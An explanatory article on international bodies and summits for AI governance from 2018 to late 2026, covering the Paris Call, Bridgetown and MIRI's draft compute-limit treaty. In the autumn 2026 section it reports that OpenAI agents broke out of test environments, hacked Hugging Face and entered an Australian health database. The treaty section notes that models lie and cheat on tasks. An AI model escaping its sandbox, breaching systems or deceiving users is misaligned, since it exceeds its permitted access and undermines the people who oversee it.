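# International bodies for overseeing advanced AI, and the dispute over central control

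## What an international AI body could do, and which ones exist

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) is a lasting organisation or forum through which states, sometimes with companies, act together on AI. In 2018, before today's chatbots, France and Canada wanted to create an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Since then, researchers, companies and governments have proposed dozens more bodies, from a committee of scientists that writes reports to an agency with the right to halt a company's work. They disagree about which of these the world needs, and some think it needs none.

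A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People almost everywhere use these models or are affected by how others use them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that a government that regulates its own developers carefully is still exposed to risks from developers elsewhere. A model that can help its user design a toxic chemical or find holes in software can do so in any country, and an accident with a badly tested system can spread well beyond the place where someone deployed it. The paper adds that a state that expects large geopolitical gains from AI has a reason to regulate its own firms lightly. Ho and two of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and another at OpenAI, so the argument came partly from inside the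 industry. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, similarly treats national rules as insufficient for markets and risks that cross borders.

No institution has authority over all the frontier developers, but it doesn't follow that somebody should create one. The literature review *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) describes several routes that need no new body. A large jurisdiction can regulate alone in ways that affect other countries, as the United States does with its export controls on chips. Lawyers can argue that existing international law, such as human rights law, already covers AI. Existing organisations can widen their work to include it. Maas and Villalobos also warn that people who draw analogies with bodies from decades ago tend to overlook governments' recent preference for extending old institutions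 over founding new ones.

### Seven functions

Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals for new AI institutions by what each institution would do, and arrived at seven models.

The mildest thing such a body could do is assess the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research and leaves the decisions to governments. An AI panel would start from a weaker position. The IPCC followed nearly twenty years of multilateral assessments, and its authors had a mature science to summarise. Ho and his co-authors note that 234 scientists wrote one recent IPCC assessment from some 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison when Ho's paper was written, and companies hold much of the data.

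Norm-setting bodies help governments agree on a response once they broadly agree on the problem. The yearly conferences of the parties to the UN climate convention are a familiar example. If every country takes part, they may agree only on what the least willing will accept. A smaller group of like-minded states may agree on more, but it may also leave out a country with important AI firms, usually a concern about China.

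An international body could go further by setting standards and certifying that states meet them. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for aviation, and states can close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification. Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed the same approach for AI, usually called jurisdictional certification. An international body would certify that states regulate AI to a common standard, and members would limit trade with states that do not. Each state would police its own companies, so trade secrets would stay within the country. The standards could be based on capability thresholds, which are measured levels of dangerous ability at which agreed duties begin to apply.

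More proposals concern inspection and enforcement than any other function, and they are often described as calls for "an IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For AI, verification (checking by one party, or by a body acting for all, that others keep an agreement) would probably begin with compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), because large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Many who want such a body worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

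The IAEA took decades to gain its current powers. States founded it in 1957, and it adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role against proliferation only with the treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997, forty years after its founding. AI developers would not wait that long. Maas and Villalobos also report doubts that states would ever agree to oversight this intrusive, even if it worked technically.

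Far fewer people have worked on emergency response. The World Health Organization can declare a public health emergency of international concern, which alerts every government at once, and an AI body could do the same for a dangerous model or a spreading cyberattack. The weakness is that such a body acts after the system is already loose.

CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states fund together, is a well-known model for joint research. Some proposals for an AI version would limit it to safety research, while others would have it build frontier models. Andrea Miotti's proposal goes furthest, with a single multinational facility and a moratorium for everyone else above a set amount of compute. That plan is a prohibition regime rather than just a research laboratory, so anyone who supports "a CERN for AI" should say which of the two they mean.

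Finally, an international body could share access to AI. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pays for immunisation in low-income countries, and an AI counterpart could buy or build models for states that cannot afford their own. But a general-purpose model good enough to be worth sharing may also be good enough to misuse. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank offers a partial answer, since it supplies only states that meet its conditions.

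Ho and colleagues grouped eight functions into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to AI, and an AI Safety Project would do joint research on safety. The two lists agree on five of the seven models, because the Governance Organization covers both standards and enforcement. Ho's group proposed nothing for emergencies and no separate forum for political consensus, though the Governance Organization's job includes norms.

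Ho's group also made a grid matching functions to aims, which is more useful than the overlap. For the safe development and use of AI, they gave a plain yes to building scientific consensus, setting standards and helping states meet them, but only a "maybe" to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. For managing geopolitical rivalry, they gave a yes to monitoring and controlling inputs, and a no to setting standards. If that is right, much of the disagreement over how strong a body should be is about which problem it should address. Someone who fears careless developers can be content with good standards, while someone who fears a race between states would want monitoring and control of inputs.

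### Three meanings of "centralised"

People who argue for or against "centralised" governance of AI often mean different things by the word. It can refer to the number of bodies, their power (whether a body may only inform, may set standards, or may forbid), or their membership (all states, a club, two great powers, or a mixture of states and firms). In what follows, *centralised oversight* means that one international authority sets or enforces rules that bind states or firms. A single forum that only informs or convenes does not count, even if it is global.

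The three can vary independently in practice. The IPCC is one body with nearly universal membership and no power over anyone. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, is a club, yet many states outside it adopt its standards because they see it as in their interest. Nuclear weapons fall under a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject with none in charge, and one of those institutions has inspectors.

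Power also has more levels than the three words suggest. Ho's group describe increasingly strict forms of monitoring, which are also increasingly hard to agree on. At the lowest level, states report on themselves, as under the Paris climate agreement. Above that, an organisation such as ICAO checks whether governments have adopted and enforced good rules. At the highest level, inspectors find and visit large data centres.

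The table places the main positions on the three scales. It is rough, since people within each camp differ.

| Position | How many bodies | How much power | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authority that can restrict development | One for frontier models | To forbid | All states with frontier developers, ideally every state |
| No global regulator, open innovation | No new regulator | To inform, at most | States and firms that choose to cooperate |
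| A body for standards and testing | One lead body, with national institutes | To set standards; states enforce | Willing states, with firms taking part |
| Bodies open to every state | One or a few, in or near the UN | Mainly to inform, convene and share access | All states |
| Start with a few states | One small arrangement at first | From exchanging information to mutual limits | Two powers or a club |
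| Several overlapping bodies | Many | Different for each | Different for each |

Slogans about governing AI tend to settle one question, such as a body's membership or its power, and leave the others open. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", as Xinhua reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A government could accept this claim about membership while refusing the new body any power. The campaign group PauseAI wants an agency whose approval developers would need for training runs above a certain size. That demand is about power, but it also implies broad membership, because a ban with large gaps in its coverage would achieve little. Objections also differ in whether they concern membership or power. Some defenders of open-weight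 models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them, object to central control no matter who exercises it. In their view it would entrench the leading laboratories, and a national regulator with the same powers would be no better.

### The bodies that exist

By late 2026 the world had a good many international bodies for AI, nearly all of them young.

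| Body | Founded | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence and reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025 | All UN member states, with firms and others attending | Convenes |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 founding states, including China and Russia | Promotes cooperation; no announced power over firms |
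| International network of AI institutes | November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Shares methods of testing |
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | OECD members and other states that adhere | Recommends |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | The G7 and the EU | Voluntary code of conduct for developers |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force | The EU is the only party | Would bind states |
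| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | Two states | Talks and a channel for incidents |

The institutes in the network are AI safety or security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The US calls its talks with China a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration has used "superintelligence" as its name for AI since September 2026; elsewhere the word means AI far more capable than people. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organization's aims as cooperation and global governance that keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system.

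None of these bodies can compel a developer to do anything, though the convention comes closest.

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention would require the states that join to ensure that AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law are assessed, and to put safeguards in place. Regulators could also ban or suspend particular uses, according to Mobile World Live's *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*. The convention prescribes no specific penalties, as DataGuidance noted in *CoE Convention on AI* (2024). Any state may apply to join. Twenty states and the EU had signed by mid-June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's list and the Dutch Treaty Database, which records a later signature by Albania. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China.

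Signing the convention does little by itself. According to LexBlog, it takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe announced that the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reported that the EU was still the only signatory to have ratified in September. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. Until the convention takes effect, signatories' only legal duty is the one under the general law of treaties not to defeat its object and purpose.

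Portfolio draws on the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, and governments get credit for supporting it, but its procedures are not yet operating. Part of the delay is ordinary parliamentary business, and part may be caution about the Conference of the Parties, the assembly of member governments that would interpret the convention and monitor its application. Over time, the assembly could build shared expectations that narrow a government's domestic options, even though it would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Governments already care who would control it. An EU decision on EUR-Lex shows that the EU intends to seek 27 votes there, one for each of its member states.

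If the convention received the ratifications it still needs, it would bind the states that had ratified it. Each state would have to write the convention's duties into domestic law before those duties applied to companies. The convention would not lead the American government to impose duties on its own developers unless the United States also ratified it, and China is further from ratifying than the United States.

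Governments acting in their own jurisdictions set the rules that can compel AI companies, and no international AI body had to approve them. The EU's AI Act already places duties on companies that sell into the European market, including documentation, risk management and transparency, and the EU intends to carry out the convention mainly through that law. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict the sale of advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China, which Ho and colleagues listed in 2023 as the only existing control on the inputs to AI.

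## How AI summits and UN meetings have changed since 2023

Until 2023, international agreements on AI mostly set out principles. The OECD's members adopted theirs in May 2019, the French and Canadian plan for an expert panel became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. All three predate ChatGPT, and none treated the most capable models as a separate danger.

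### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government invited governments, companies and researchers to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned that AI could cause serious or even catastrophic harm, whether intentionally or by accident, according to an op-ed in La Tribune's *Sécurité de l'IA*. They agreed to keep working on the problem together but took on no specific duties.

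At Bletchley, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release. Governments also asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, to lead a scientific report on advanced AI. dpa-AFX's *First International AI Safety Report Published* (2025) describes the first full edition, which drew on 100 independent experts and had a mandate from more than 30 countries, again including the United States and China. Britain's science ministry provided staff support. The report is the closest thing the summits have produced to the IPCC's work on climate.

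Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with the leaders meeting by video. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. The signatories included the United States but not China.

The companies' text from Seoul matters more than the governments'. Sixteen firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral in France, G42 in the United Arab Emirates, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, which severe risks it would consider intolerable, and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. If its precautions could not do that, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

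On paper, no other commitment from these meetings goes further, because this one covers building a model as well as releasing it. But the companies had not yet defined the thresholds, which they agreed to do with governments and others before the next summit, in early 2025. They gave no outside body the power to decide that a model had crossed one. Bengio welcomed the commitments and said that regulation would have to accompany them.

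The governments agreed in Seoul to connect their AI safety institutes, and the network started work that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety".

France hosted the third summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, and renamed it the AI Action Summit. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit's statement (AI Action Summit, 2025), which concentrates on digital divides, the UN's development goals and open AI models. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and wrote that they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", in a passage reproduced on the website AI for Less Suffering. They added no thresholds, although the companies had agreed in Seoul to have them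 ready by then.

PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris* counted 61 states among the first signatories of the Paris summit text, including China, France and India. The United States and Britain did not sign, apparently for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and he cautioned against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The columnist Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, quoted a British spokesperson who said the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance". The British government also cited the national interest.

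Much of the Paris summit focused on investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU wanted to mobilise €200 billion. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes participating organisations hastily arranging sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city.

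India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 February 2026. More than 80 governments endorsed its declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. Its measures are voluntary and include a charter on spreading access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. Companies made separate commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Neither the declaration nor these commitments limit what anyone may build. Before the summit opened, an open letter in TV BUS's *Frente a los riesgos, volver a poner la seguridad* complained that the summit's programme criticised regulation as a brake on innovation, and that the series had gone from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

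### Four meetings in 2026

The G7, which had adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, met at Evian in France in June 2026. TV BUS's *¡El G7 no debe acelerar sino asegurar la IA!* argued beforehand that the group had lost interest in safety. It said that Italy's presidency handed the Hiroshima process to the OECD in 2024, and that by the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders were presenting trust in AI as a way to reassure customers. On 29 May 2026 the G7's digital ministers promised both "safe and responsible" AI and faster adoption. They discussed dangers mainly in terms of child protection and the environment, and welcomed a few more companies to the Hiroshima process.

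The Evian summit mattered mostly because political leaders met the heads of AI companies there on 17 June. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, describes Macron's larger meeting in November as a continuation of those contacts.

The mood had changed by September, after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month, called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France justified bringing the matter to a body that deals with peace and security by saying that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological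 and chemical knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Three company heads addressed the Council: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei's requests to governments included common testing standards. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband took the warnings as proof that governments could not leave prevention to the companies. The American speaker rejected any new global governance structure, and the Chinese ambassador warned against technology blocs. The session was a briefing, so it produced no resolution and created no body to continue the work.

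Two days earlier, leaders of more than twenty countries had called for stronger human control over the most advanced systems. France did not sign their statement, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, but it was already preparing its own.

#### The Paris Call

Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, on 9 November. They agreed on the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which states near the top that no "actor, be it a State, a company or an international organization," can manage all the risks alone. A supporter of a strong global agency could still sign that, since the agency would need help from states and firms, but the Call does not propose one. It contains three commitments, which ABC Color reported in some detail.

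The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would build on existing frameworks and the work of the network of institutes. Evaluators would assess malicious use, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and scenarios in which people lose control of a system. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

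Under the second, signatories would warn each other earlier and report serious incidents, including possible losses of control. They agreed to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on this, but not to create one. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The third assigns responsibilities. Developers promised to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, build in ways to shut them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

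Six states initially signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies also signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026): OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, as did the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* lists Japan as an endorser, but Stanciuc and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* do not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment and said that states might monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International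 security of the AI* (2026).

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reported. The text supports that objection, since it sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

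Sixteen companies had already signed joint safety commitments in Seoul, including five of the Paris ten (Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI), so the French presidency was generous in saying that the Call brought together, for the first time, company commitments to a coordinated international response. Google, Amazon, Samsung and Zhipu signed in Seoul but not in Paris. The companies in Seoul promised not to build a model whose risks they could not keep below a threshold, while those in Paris promised a means of switching a model off but did not say when they would have to use it. The Call is newer in that governments and companies signed one text with duties for both, and much of it (the repository, the reporting and the whistleblower channels) is specific enough that an outsider could check a year later whether it exists.

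The Call stayed open for signature. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, dpa-AFX reported. If he counted on the same basis as the first lists, twelve governments and one company had joined in that time. He also argued that companies should have to agree to the Call's principles to gain access to markets. That would make the Call very different, because a company such as Google or Meta could then lose business by not signing. His proposal resembles jurisdictional certification, except that the condition would apply directly to companies. France could not impose it alone, since the EU makes the rules for its single market.

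#### Bridgetown

Macron gave those figures in a video message to the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers wanted to close the gap between growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

At the summit, Guterres called on member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, develop it within a year, and back it with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Countries could start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*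 (2026). In WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he speaks of common terminology, comparable assessments and countries learning from one another's serious incidents, but does not ask for uniform national rules.

How much power this would give anyone depends on what "oversight" turns out to mean, since Guterres's words would fit both a panel that reviews how states test models and an inspectorate. He cannot make governments negotiate, and he leaves office at the end of December. He said he would advise his successor to make the issue a priority, but the UN had not yet chosen one when HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* summarised his remarks.

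In the summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, participants urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. They also proposed shared regional pools of AI processors, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. She also reported support among participants for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres had proposed a global fund for building capacity, alongside a UN-supported network of 27 centres in five regions.

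### The eight meetings compared

| Meeting | Participants | Did the US and China sign? | Role of companies | Main subject | Binding? | Follow-up | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU signed | Both | Eight promised deeper access to models before release | Severe risks from frontier models | No | International AI Safety Report; more summits | None for governments |
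| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU at leaders' level; 16 companies | US yes, China no (one Chinese company signed) | Signed their own commitments | Keeping dangerous models below thresholds | No | Network of AI institutes | Thresholds due by the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 100 countries attended; about 60 signed | China yes, US no | Investors; safety frameworks shown off site | Inclusion, open models, investment | No | Observatory on AI's energy use | None |
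| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 governments signed | Both | Commitments on usage data and languages | Access and development | No | Voluntary networks and platforms | None |
| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | G7 leaders and company heads | US is a member, China is not | Met the leaders | Safe AI and faster adoption | No | Macron's November meeting | None |
| Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Council members and invited speakers | Nothing to sign; both spoke | Three company heads testified | Safety risks, loss of control | No | None | None |
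| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six states and ten companies at first | Neither | Signed the same text as governments | Testing, incidents, responsibility | No | Public repository; incident mechanism to be studied | None |
| Bridgetown, 23 November 2026 | UN, Barbados, other governments, companies | No signatories named | Took part in the discussion | Safety, and capacity in the Global South | No | Guterres wants a framework with independent oversight | One year, at his request |

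Many people who work on AI safety think the AI summits got worse after Seoul. Andrea Miotti, who wants a moratorium on the largest models, called a leaked draft of the 2025 Paris statement "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk", according to Transformer's *Leaked*. The physicist Max Tegmark said the draft almost looked like an attempt to undo Bletchley. RUSI went further than most and said discussion of risk had been cut from the main programme.

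They are right that the subject changed. The two summits after Seoul put development and investment first, and New Delhi's declaration left severe risk to voluntary projects. But the summits had little force to begin with. The column on binding force has "No" in every row, including Bletchley's, and governments never promised at any summit to restrict a model. The firmest promise came from companies. That promise lost support in Paris, where governments could have put the missing thresholds into an agreed text but only took note of the companies' commitments.

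Some safety work also continued outside the plenary sessions and is not reflected in the summit declarations. France created its own evaluation institute in the same month as the Paris summit. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* lists the institute's projects for 2026 and 2027, which include establishing France's place in the international network and studying systemic risks and AI agents.

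Other observers think the wider agenda was an improvement. eTrade for all published an analysis welcoming the focus in Paris on jobs, consumer protection and market concentration, which it considered more immediate than the long-term risks that dominated at Bletchley. Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* counted 62 signatories in Paris, 32 more than at Bletchley, and New Delhi had more still. Governments with no frontier developer at home have a fair complaint if the countries that do have one write the agenda, and a gathering of 100 countries partly addresses it.

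The growth in signatories is less solid than it appears, because each host drafted a new text and each government decided again whether to sign. No organisation gained members. The United States signed in Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and China signed in Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, so only the Bletchley and New Delhi texts have both signatures. Neither government would have to change its policy to honour either text. The Seoul company commitments and the Paris Call are more demanding, and far fewer parties signed them. Norm-setting bodies with broad membership tend to face this trade-off between wide participation and demanding commitments.

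A summit's design doesn't fully explain its outcome. The American administration changed in January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and a host with a different agenda might also have failed to get Vance's signature. There have been too few summits to separate the effect of an agenda from the effect of an election.

### Autumn 2026 and the plans for 2027

In one respect, attention clearly returned to safety in the autumn. Within two months, the Security Council discussed loss of control, developers promised ways to shut their systems down, and the UN co-hosted a summit with "safety" in its name for the first time. Attention had also spread well beyond specialists. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 statements in September's UN General Debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. (Global Issues, citing a UN report, gives 135 leaders that week,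 up from three in 2017.) The year's incidents, and company heads who now ask for controls themselves, seem to have caused this shift more than the earlier summits did.

AI safety has returned to the agenda, but the coalition of 2023 has not re-formed. At Bletchley, the United States and China signed the same warning. Neither signed the Paris Call in November 2026, and at a Council session that September, the United States objected to global governance while China objected to exclusive clubs. Unlike Bletchley, the Bridgetown summit combined safety with the concerns of the intervening years. Guterres asked for oversight, while the summit's call to action was for money and computing power. That combination may be necessary, since poorer states have little reason to support a safety framework that offers them nothing.

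The autumn texts are more practical than the 2023 one. If the Paris signatories build the repository and a working system for reporting incidents, they will have gone further than the Bletchley declaration. Readers can check this in a year. *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (Journal du Net, 2026) summarises an interview in which Macron told *Les Echos* that "the beginning" of regulation for frontier AI was under way. He wants a European law that France can then press the Americans, Canadians and others to copy. Even Macron, the Call's sponsor, therefore treats it as a first step toward rules that somebody else would have to enforce.

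Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027, continuing the series that began at Bletchley. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is to meet in New York the same year, and would be one place to negotiate the framework Guterres wants. His deadline, taken literally, falls in November 2027.

The G20 leaders are due to meet first, in Miami in mid-December 2026, with the United States as host. The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the other countries with large AI industries, so an agreement there would cover far more developers than the Paris Call does. The United States has included lighter regulation and new technology among its themes for the year. It has given no sign that it wants the meeting to produce rules for frontier models, and its speech in September suggests that it does not.

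Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027 with nearly the opposite plan. Miliband told the Security Council that his government would make control of AI central to the discussions and seek a single set of global standards. Prime Minister Andy Burnham repeated the plan at Macron's meeting in November and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. British officials can set the agenda and chair the talks, but the G20 works by consensus, so they would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. The American government has just told the UN it wants no new global structure, and the Chinese government wants every country to choose its own technology.

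## The case for an international authority that can restrict development

Britain hopes to get common standards out of the G20, but some researchers and campaigners think standards would not be enough. They want an international authority that could stop a company from training a model at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the AI systems that companies are trying to build could do irreversible harm, up to human extinction, and no country would be out of reach.
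2. The danger comes from the system itself, so it is the same whoever builds it.
3. No company or state will hold back for long while its rivals carry on.
4. Therefore states need a binding limit on development that covers every developer, with inspections so that each can trust the others to keep it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make this case at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same year.

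Proponents base the first premise on how companies make models. Developers use an automated process to set the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, rather than writing that behaviour line by line. Nobody can confidently explain from those numbers why a model acted as it did, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal. Current models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. If a system far more capable than people had the same faults, people might not be able to correct it.

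Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But the argument doesn't require most researchers to agree, or the probability to be as high as 10%, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants for much smaller risks.

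The second premise holds best for loss of control, because a system that nobody can control is equally dangerous whether its developer is careful or reckless. It holds less well for other dangers. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as global threats. Anyone who mainly fears concentrated power will care who builds the system first. President Trump also seems to think this matters, and so to reject the premise. He told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

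On the third premise, Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A pause by only the two countries might last a couple of years. These are rough guesses from 2025. Bengio accepts only part of the premise. The companies say they would slow down if they could, and he told the Council, "They can." He called the race a product of the companies' own choices, but he still wants governments to act because they shouldn't count on the companies to choose differently.

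Some people accept the danger but still resist the fourth step. Dario Amodei told the same meeting that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for common testing standards, better verification, incident reporting and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The requests it lists do not include a body that could halt a training run.

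The American speaker at that meeting, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, objected more directly that governments cannot effectively regulate a technology they do not yet fully understand, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). Scher and colleagues agree that these systems are poorly understood, but they see that as a reason to restrict development in the meantime. Because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, they would set the limits low.

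Another objection is that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may always take far fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders win in the end, as they might in computer security, attackers could have better tools for a while.

### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft would forbid its members from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No test can show in advance that a training run will produce superintelligence, so the working rules are based on the amount of computation used.

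The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, used about three times that much, so the limit was already below the frontier when it was set. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need permission and would have to open their code and training data to inspectors before starting, use only techniques from an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Officials could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Below 10²² FLOP, developers would not have to report anything.

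People could keep using existing models, but further training of each would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The treaty also allows exceptions to the ceiling for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

A limit on computation would not stop progress for long, because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount. The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many unmonitored sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Members would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

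To enforce the ceiling, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Within 120 days, each state would submit a register listing each cluster's location, the types and number of its chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners could keep their chips and run permitted work on them.

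The figure of 16 was chosen to fit the training limits. On the paper's assumptions, a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could finish a small project, but one large enough to be banned would be impractically slow.

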